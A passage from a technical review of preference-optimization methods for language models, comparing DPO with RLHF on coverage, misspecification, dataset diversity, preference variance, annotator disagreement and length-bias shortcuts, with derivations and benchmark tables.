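Song and colleagues object that the three-response example assumes the labels are certain and lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors about reward. The first part of the objection is weak in math and code, where an answer checker does supply certain labels. The example also works without certainty. If A won 90% of comparisons and $\beta$ were 1, the loss would require only that A be nine times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.09 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.90 for the third response would satisfy it.

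Their own argument rests on an assumption more favourable to DPO, that the reward implied by the trained policy is nearly correct for every response the reference model writes. Suppose this reward is too low by just 0.01 for both A and B. At $\beta = 0.1$, each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have, and the missing 9.5% has to go to C. The reference model never writes C, so the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

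Song and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need coverage of all responses, while RLHF needs it only near the reference model. In their analysis, the reference model writes the responses in the dataset. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{all}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{all}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

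Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_K$, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most of the order of

$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_K\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for RLHF, with } K = 2R/\beta,$$

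where $R$ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. Since $C_K$ is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$, RLHF's guarantee is at least as good.

The global condition cannot realistically be met for long solutions. It must cover a policy that always writes the 300-token textbook solution from the earlier example, to which the reference model assigns a log-probability of −300 nats, so $C_{\text{all}}$ would have to be at least $e^{300}$. The local condition is much weaker but still demanding. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $K$ is 20 nats, which is large enough to include a policy that always gives one response to which the reference model assigns a probability of about two in a billion.

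RLHF's advantage also depends on the limit $R$. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no comparable limit on its implied reward. However, Song and colleagues' result is a worst case. It shows that some policy fits the data well but performs terribly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that it's unclear whether DPO would ever return that policy.

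In this analysis, RLHF learns its reward model from the same fixed pairs as DPO, and its online samples add no new labels. They only help keep the policy close to the reference model. Song and colleagues therefore developed Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed from unlabelled responses sampled from the current model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8B Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats.

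HyPO did little to improve math performance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 74.9% of GSM8K problems before training, 73.6% after DPO on UltraFeedback's chat pairs and 73.8% after HyPO on the same pairs. HyPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model cannot supply examples of correct reasoning. HyPO also did worse than PPO on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better to new responses.

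### Good answers missing from the data

Poor coverage can also leave out the best answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that if a high-reward response never appears in the data, a DPO update leaves its probability unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The proof by Pan and colleagues treats each response's log-ratio as a separate quantity, ignoring that probabilities must add up to 1. In the table above, the unjudged response rose from 49% to 78% even though no comparison included it. The theorem is better read as a statement about the training signal, which does not favour a good response over a bad one if the data contain neither.

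A real model shares its weights across responses, so it can generalise to responses the data never compares. Song and colleagues showed this with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and a reward that was a weighted sum of those numbers. The preference data covered only 50 of them and left out the best response. DPO and online training both made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average.

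The same mechanism made "Yes" more likely when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". It helps when the features that separate chosen from rejected responses also mark better responses outside the data. For example, a habit of checking each result might carry over to new math problems, but a preference for one particular final answer would not.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

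$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For a response that neither distribution contains, the ratio is 0/0, so the formula is undefined. Among other responses, the policy favours those that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Pan and colleagues infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the rejected responses matter less once they differ enough from the chosen ones.

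To test this, they collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the 8B SFT model from the *Tulu 3* recipe on different combinations. The table shows results for about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with chat quality measured by length-corrected win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

| Chosen | Rejected | Chat | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 12.7% | 76.8% |
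| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 80.4% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 80.8% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 79.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 79.5% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 78.6% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 79.3% |

On chat, varying the chosen response changed the score by about 11 points, and varying the rejected response changed it by 3. On GSM8K, each changed the score by less than 2 points, with no clear order. The evidence that chosen quality matters more than rejected quality is therefore strong for chat and weak for math. The prompts were also general, and the responses were ranked by reward model score, which may not match correctness.

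Better chosen responses usually also widen the quality gap within a pair. To isolate the effect of the gap, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses fixed and replaced the rejected ones, roughly halving the gap. The chat score fell only from 33.0% to 31.6%, and GSM8K accuracy went from 81.2% to 81.3%.

In another test, they fixed the chosen responses and sampled new rejected responses from the current model throughout training. They prove that with a small $\beta$, this form of DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses. The gradient weight stays near one half, so training pushes down every rejected sample with about equal weight. Doing this to a model's own samples has no effect on average, because probabilities add up to 1. That leaves the upward push on the chosen responses and a mild pull towards the reference model. The GSM8K results are consistent with this, with 79.7% accuracy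 for this form of DPO and 79.5% for SFT.

Rejected responses can still be useful in math. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, DPO with a likelihood term, using the model's own mistakes as rejected responses, clearly beat SFT on the same correct solutions.

### A test of distribution shift on safety data

Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, to test the effect of a mismatch between model and data. In each pair, they marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started with a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For comparison, they also fine-tuned this model on safe responses from SafeRLHF and used the result as the reference model. Separate evaluation models scored safety and helpfulness.

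| Training | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| After SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, while PPO's was already near its maximum. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's gain to the smaller mismatch. They found that DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the starting model on coding tasks too.

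However, imitating safe responses makes a model safer even without DPO. The Alpaca model gave safe responses 41.6% of the time before DPO. Xu and colleagues also list an SFT model at 52.1%, which is probably the one with the extra fine-tuning. If so, DPO added 13.8 points to the Alpaca model and 19.7 to the SFT model. Only about 6 points of the 16.4-point gap would then come from DPO working better, and the rest from starting with a safer model.

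Training on the model's own responses helped more. Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from the model with the extra fine-tuning, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Helpfulness after two rounds was −3.27, far below PPO's, so better coverage did not remove every difference between DPO and PPO.

The choice of comparisons also mattered for PPO. After Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe and pairs in which both were safe, DPO's safety rate rose to 95.8% but its helpfulness fell to −2.86. On the same data, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 and the model often refused to answer. No remaining comparison favoured a helpful answer over a safe refusal. A KL penalty can keep a policy near the reference model, but it can't supply preference information missing from the reward model's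 training data.

### Full coverage with a limited model

Even a dataset that compares every response may not be enough. The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses, and hence any reward, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the model cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward that it can, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. Statisticians call such an estimator misspecified.

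They illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 2 (best), 1 (middling) and 0 (poor). The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$ for the best response, $e^{\theta}$ for the middling one and 1 for the poor one. Raising the probability of the middling response therefore always lowers that of the best one. Training starts from $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. The table shows where DPO ends up at $\beta = 1$ with unlimited data.

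| Most common comparison | $\theta$ | Best | Middling | Poor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Middling against poor | 1.0 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| All three equally common | −0.43 | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Best against middling | −0.5 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.20 |

When nearly all comparisons are between the middling and poor responses, DPO correctly learns that the middling one is better. This model can only fit that preference by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely and leaves the average reward below its starting point, even though the labels follow the true rewards. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward, because it optimises that average directly instead of fitting the most frequent comparisons.

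The reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so this example meets Song and colleagues' global coverage condition. The two results are consistent because their guarantee for DPO assumes that the implied reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, and a model that can't express the true reward breaks that assumption.

A one-parameter model is far more constrained than a language model, which can usually fit a handful of responses to a single prompt. In practice, any conflict would more likely arise across many prompts and responses that share the same weights. For example, if a math dataset mostly compared careless solutions with slightly less careless ones, the model might learn a habit that also made its best solutions rarer. Gopalan and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

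The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra trainable number that can absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, and they are discarded after training. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark in many subjects, Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before preference training. Training on pairs from the same benchmark raised this to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller on the math questions, where DPO scored 29.0% and AuxDPO 30.8%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but the extra numbers might also help in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting.

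### A low loss with the wrong answer still ahead

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the link between the two methods from another direction. They argue that it holds only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Writing $\Delta r$ for the true reward gap, this requires

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x) > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

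for every pair. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the condition fails if the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 nats or more.

DPO can reduce its loss while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 40 nats. If training shifts this difference by 20 nats towards the chosen response, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127, but the model still favours the rejected response by 20 nats. Examples that pair a textbook solution with the model's own mistake are especially likely to start with a gap this large.

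It's less clear that the equivalence between RLHF and DPO breaks down. The formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives the same relation between rewards and log-ratios whether or not the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's own optimum also makes the rejected response more likely when their condition fails, and describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. If the model can express the true reward and the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the DPO loss is minimised at the same gap in log-ratios. Their result is more convincing as a warning that neither method guarantees that the chosen response will be more likely. Comparing two individual responses can also mislead, since a long correct solution may be less likely than a short wrong one even if the model usually solves the problem.

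Constrained Preference Optimization subtracts an amount from the margin, so the loss stays high until training has raised the chosen response's probability further relative to the rejected one's. The amount is larger when the reference model assigns a low probability to either response. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-corrected win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO.

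## Narrow prompts, similar candidate answers and uniform annotators

The coverage results explain what harm missing responses can do. Responses are usually missing because of how the pairs were collected. If the prompts come from a few topics, the pairs contain no evidence about other tasks, but training still changes how the model performs them. If the candidate answers to a prompt are similar, the labels can't show whether people would have preferred a different kind of answer. If the annotators share one outlook, or the dataset's builders merge their votes into a single label, the model can't learn that other people would have chosen differently.

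### Prompts from a few kinds of task

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares five open DPO datasets. TuluDPO and ORPO cover many kinds of task, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on general helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned each prompt to one of 12 task categories and rated its difficulty and clarity. A separate reward model scored both responses in each pair.

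Requests for information made up about half of HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and well over a third of TuluDPO and ORPO. Math came second, with 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. In the four general datasets, the reward model's ranking differed from the recorded choice in 20% to 30% of pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues used these labels to build a new mixture, UltraMix. For the first version, they removed duplicates and kept pairs that had clear prompts and in which the reward model also scored the recorded choice higher. Its 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO on average, but worse on code and on following precise instructions. They then added 17,000 math and code pairs, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.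 The table compares the datasets on two models already trained with SFT.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | 14 tests | Qwen-2.5-7B: GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 71.3% | 36.2% | 72.7% | 56.6% |
| TuluDPO | 79.5% | 22.7% | 67.2% | 54.0% | 76.8% | 43.1% | 80.5% | 59.6% |
| ORPO | 82.0% | 20.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 77.3% | 41.9% | 78.7% | 58.5% |
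| UltraFeedback | 78.5% | 18.8% | 61.6% | 51.4% | 74.9% | 39.2% | 76.1% | 58.4% |
| HelpSteer | 76.9% | 14.9% | 59.2% | 50.4% | 71.9% | 37.7% | 76.3% | 57.0% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4% | 15.1% | 70.7% | 50.2% | 72.2% | 36.3% | 84.5% | 58.1% |
| UltraMix | 82.5% | 23.6% | 69.1% | 56.0% | 82.7% | 49.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |

UltraMix had the best average on both models, and on six others that Djuhera and colleagues tested. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from variety, because UltraMix also has clearer prompts and fewer doubtful labels than its sources. The best evidence about the mix of tasks comes from the last step, which added 3,000 pairs, less than 2% of the total, and raised Llama's MATH score from 22.0% to 23.6% and its overall average by 0.7 points. However, Djuhera and colleagues chose what to add after seeing where the first version did badly on the same tests, so the final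 scores may be somewhat inflated.

The share of math prompts in a dataset is a poor predictor of how much training on it improves math performance. TuluDPO beat ORPO on MATH with a smaller share of math prompts, which Djuhera and colleagues attribute to its larger number of math pairs or to the quality of those pairs. Even that is uncertain, since a table in the same paper lists TuluDPO's math share as 5%.

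### Candidate answers with little to choose between them

Varied prompts still teach little if the candidate answers to each one are equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this for each prompt. They sample several responses, use a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that one would beat another, and take the variance of $p$ over all pairs:

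$$\text{PVar}(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big], \qquad p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big).$$

The average of $p$ is one half because each pair counts in both orders. The variance is 0 if all the responses have the same reward, and it can't exceed 0.25. It is low for a prompt like "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer every time, and high for a request for help with hacking a computer, which may get either a refusal or instructions.

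In math, suppose the answer checker decides every comparison and two answers with the same verdict tie. The variance is then half the product of the success and failure rates, which is 0.125 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.01 for one it solves 2% of the time. Selecting for high variance would therefore favour the same medium-difficulty problems that most often yield a preference pair.

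The theoretical argument is that a prompt with low variance can't produce a large update:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert \le C \cdot \text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}.$$

The factor $C$ grows with $\beta$, the length of the responses and how much the model's outputs change with its parameters. To prove the bound, Guo and colleagues separate the pairs with $p$ within $c$ of one half from the rest. The first group contributes at most a multiple of $c$ to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group makes up at most $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the pairs. The gradient is therefore at most $K_1 c + K_2\,\text{PVar}/c^2$ for constants $K_1$ and $K_2$, and this bound is smallest when $c$ is proportional to $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$.

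The first update shows why this is plausible. The gradient weight is then one half for every pair, so if a judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ with probability $p$, the average push is

$$\beta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big].$$

At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the effects of the two possible labels cancel on average, but a pair with a single label still moves the model in a direction that depends on chance.

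The bound as stated has a problem because Guo and colleagues calculate $p$ from the rewards implied by the model in training. Before the first update these rewards are all zero, so the variance is zero too, yet reliable labels still produce a gradient. The argument works better with the judge's own preferences. A second theorem allows for an outside reward model by adding an error term to the variance, but this term includes twice the largest disagreement between the two rewards over all responses, so a disagreement of 0.125 is enough to make it as large as the maximum possible variance. In practice, the case for selecting by variance depends on experiments.

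In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance and compared this with training on all the prompts. They say the labels came from humans, but Djuhera and colleagues note that they came from GPT-4. The table shows win rates on two chat benchmarks.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
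|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% of prompts | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All prompts, best checkpoint | 32.5% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
| All prompts, final checkpoint | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

Training on a tenth of the prompts worked at least as well as training on all of them, though the lead is under 2 points. Even the lowest-variance half of the prompts delivered most of the improvement when Guo and colleagues let a reward model choose the best and worst responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. That half gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.8%, compared with 34.9% for a random half and 36.2% for the highest-variance half.

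Preference variance can also be high when the responses lack variety. It requires some responses to be better than others, which can be true of ten attempts at the same method. Two correct proofs that use different ideas add nothing to the variance if the judge rates them equally.

### Preferences that no label can reveal

When a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, both groups have to choose by other qualities, such as warmth or clarity, and their labels may be identical. More annotators won't help, because religious content is equally absent from both responses and cancels out of the reward gap.

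Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to introduce a study of how often it happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who saw everyday chatbot prompts and chose between four replies. Three replies were hand-picked to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a model's default reply. The main scales came from the World Values Survey and ran from traditional to secular values and from valuing security to valuing self-expression.

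People's choices varied widely within every country, but when the researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, almost all the replies fell towards the secular and self-expressive ends. The replies matched 41% of people's preferences. A typical set of four sampled replies had only a 15% chance of including a traditional reply and a 30% chance of including one that emphasised security. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not reliably help.

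Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The two figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

To test whether the candidate replies affect what a model can learn, they took prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators from many countries, and had GPT-4o choose the reply that best fitted a given value. They trained two Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO. When judged on the same value, the models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Those trained on deliberately varied candidates from one model won around 70% to 90% of the time.

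GPT-4o both judged the responses used in training and evaluated the trained models, so the results show what a model can learn from the candidates but not whether real users would be happier. They also show that sampling new responses isn't enough on its own. GRPO samples from the current model, but it also made little progress when the stored replies it had to beat were all alike.

Likewise, if every candidate solution to a math problem uses algebra, no label can show that a geometric proof would have been shorter or easier to check.

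Zhang and colleagues used the varied sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

### Averaging a divided population

Most public datasets don't allow this. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that these datasets generally have one annotator per pair or combine several votes into one label. It cites an analysis of two datasets that kept the separate votes, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Simple error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements.

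A forced choice can also create disagreement where there is none. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent. For 79% of the 107 prompts, picking a single winner would discard another response that most of the judges also accepted. But each prompt had only three judges, who accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. The study is good evidence that people often accept several answers, but the 79% figure can't show that they do so because of different cultural outlooks.

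Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or 0.41. At $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the log-probability of A relative to B is 4.1 nats higher than under the reference model. If the reference model produces both answers equally often, the odds of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the optimal policy produces A 98% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

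| Share of people who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Taking a majority vote first makes this worse. With three judges drawn from the 60% and 40% groups, A wins 65% of the time.

RLHF produces the same distortion. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that it has the same optimum as DPO, with each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had shown that even a perfect reward model doesn't prevent the distortion. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference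 collapse.

Raising $\beta$ to 1 restores the 60% share only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If that model writes A 5% of the time, the optimal share of A is 7% at $\beta = 1$ and 75% at $\beta = 0.1$. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, so a large $\beta$ would mostly preserve that imbalance.

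Whether collapse is a fault depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that if the minority votes are mistakes, favouring the majority removes noise. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 41.1%, from 36.7% with plain DPO. But AlpacaEval 2 uses a single automatic judge, so this result can't show whether the annotators it gave less weight were careless or had different tastes.

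### Modelling the strength of a preference

DPO's $\beta$ also fixes how sharply people are supposed to react to a difference in quality. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let it vary. (Their method has no connection with the MixDPO that runs SFT on difficult pairs.) They treat $\beta$ as a random draw from a distribution, learn the shape of that distribution during training, and average over it:

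$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.19 with equal probability, so its average is still 0.1. If training has already moved the model 50 nats towards the response that a new label rejects, that label has about a sixteenth of the effect it would have under DPO. The effect is smaller because a label that contradicts such a large gap is much more likely to reflect a weak preference ($\beta = 0.01$) than a strong one.

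Imai and colleagues tested log-normal and gamma distributions. The table shows how often each trained model beat an SFT model on the same dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Anthropic HH is an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a narrower group of annotators.

| Dataset | Pythia-2.8B: DPO | Log-normal | Gamma | Llama-3.2-1B: DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
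| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version was never worse than DPO, and the gains were largest for Pythia on the two more varied datasets. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH. The learned spread of $\beta$ tended to be smaller on Anthropic HH, which is consistent with its annotators being more uniform.

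MixDPO doesn't solve the averaging problem, because it models how strongly people feel, not which side they are on. With the two values of $\beta$ above and a 60% majority for A, the optimal policy still produces A more than 98% of the time. The loss can also treat a firm minority view as a weak preference, since both contradict the majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys methods that model opposing sides. A common one sorts annotators into groups and fits a separate reward for each. The system can then offer several answers or pick the one that suits a particular user.

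### Fewer approaches over many attempts

In math and code, the loss of variety matters most when the model can try a problem many times. Slocum and colleagues give the example of geometry problems, some of which need a classical proof and others coordinates. Suppose classical methods solve 60% of the problems, coordinates solve the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which method a problem needs. If an answer checker labels pairs containing one attempt of each kind, the classical attempt wins 60% of the time. This is the same as the averaging example, with methods in place of opinions. The table assumes that the right method always works, the wrong one never does, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

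| Policy | Classical attempts | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Optimum for rewards of 1 and 0 | 88% | 58% | 89% |
| Optimum for preference pairs | 98% | 60% | 66% |

Both kinds of training improve single-attempt accuracy and lower pass@10, but training on preference pairs lowers pass@10 much more. The average rewards of the two methods differ by only 0.2, whereas the pairs imply a gap of 0.41. The narrowing happens because the model learns one habit for problems that need different ones. If it could recognise the type of problem, it would have no reason to give up either method, and two methods that both solve a problem would receive the same reward.

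Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One, with weight $\beta$, keeps the policy's responses likely under the reference model, while the other, with weight $\alpha$, rewards variety. The optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 1$ an evenly balanced reference model leads to a 60% share for A whatever the value of $\beta$. They report higher accuracy on difficult math problems when the model gets repeated attempts. Quality declines when $\alpha$ is too large, so values between $\beta$ and 1 worked best. Xiao and colleagues saw a more severe decline when they replaced the KL penalty with a reward for variety alone. The perplexity of OPT-1.3B's text rose from about 7 to over 2,300, which indicates gibberish, and they had to restore the penalty for responses that are unlikely under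 the reference model.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

Choosing pairs differently can also encourage variety, without changing the loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them. DPO would usually pair the best response with the worst. Their method, DivPO, chooses the most unusual of the responses that score close to the best and rejects the most typical of those that score close to the worst. A setting $\rho$ determines how close, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst scores. They measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, the rarity of its words or another model's judgement.

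In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. Before training, it named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The table shows the number of different values as a share of valid outputs, averaged over names, cities and occupations.

| Training | Variety | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
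| Offline SFT | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Offline DivPO (word rarity) | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Online DivPO (word rarity) | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 45.6% more variety is the percentage-point difference between online DivPO and online DPO. In relative terms, online DivPO produced over six times as much variety. Online DPO also left the model with far less variety than offline DPO did. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that a model learning from its own output gets less varied training data as its responses become less varied.

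In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but a reward model rated its lists 6.4% lower. The trade-off was milder when the model expanded the lists into full stories. At $\rho = 10\%$, DivPO's stories contained 4% more distinct words than DPO's and scored almost the same.

Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test DivPO on math. With an answer checker, it would choose the most unusual correct solution and reject the most common kind of mistake. That might preserve less common methods, and lowering the probability of a likely mistake should cause less squeezing than lowering that of an unlikely one. But an unusual solution may have reached the right answer by luck, so its steps would need checking.

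### When narrow data is the better choice

A narrow dataset can be the most efficient choice if the model will be used for an equally narrow task. In Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, Code-Preference-Pairs gave both models their highest HumanEval scores, ahead of every general dataset and UltraMix. It raised Llama from 57.9% to 70.7% and Qwen from 72.7% to 84.5%. Someone building a tool that only completes Python functions would have little reason to add pairs about travel plans or role play.

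The effect on other abilities varied by model. Llama lost 9.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 6 to 7 points on two tests of common sense. Qwen lost less than 3 points on any test and improved on average. A developer who wants to keep other abilities therefore has to test them on the specific model being trained.

Uniform judges can also be an advantage. Correctness tasks need a single standard, and an answer checker applies one to every solution. A model that gets only one attempt benefits from settling on the most reliable method. The same data is less useful if the model later has to search through many attempts, or if users bring problems that need a different method.

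UltraMix is a compromise. Its first version combined general data with only the highest-scoring fifth of the eligible code pairs. The final mixture came within about 2 points of Code-Preference-Pairs on HumanEval for both models, and Llama's scores on the science and common-sense tests improved slightly instead of falling.

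## Length, formatting and agreement biases in preference pairs

Annotators' preferences for a feature of the responses partly cancel out when they disagree, but not when they share the same bias. If most chosen responses are longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable than the rejected ones, a model can lower its loss by learning that feature alone, which is known as shortcut learning. The model can then predict the labels well without learning what makes an answer correct.

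### A shortcut that lowers the loss

Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, and a model learns nothing except to favour longer responses. Its margin is $m$ when the longer response won and $-m$ when it lost, so the average DPO loss is

$$0.8\,\ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.2\,\ln(1+e^{m}).$$

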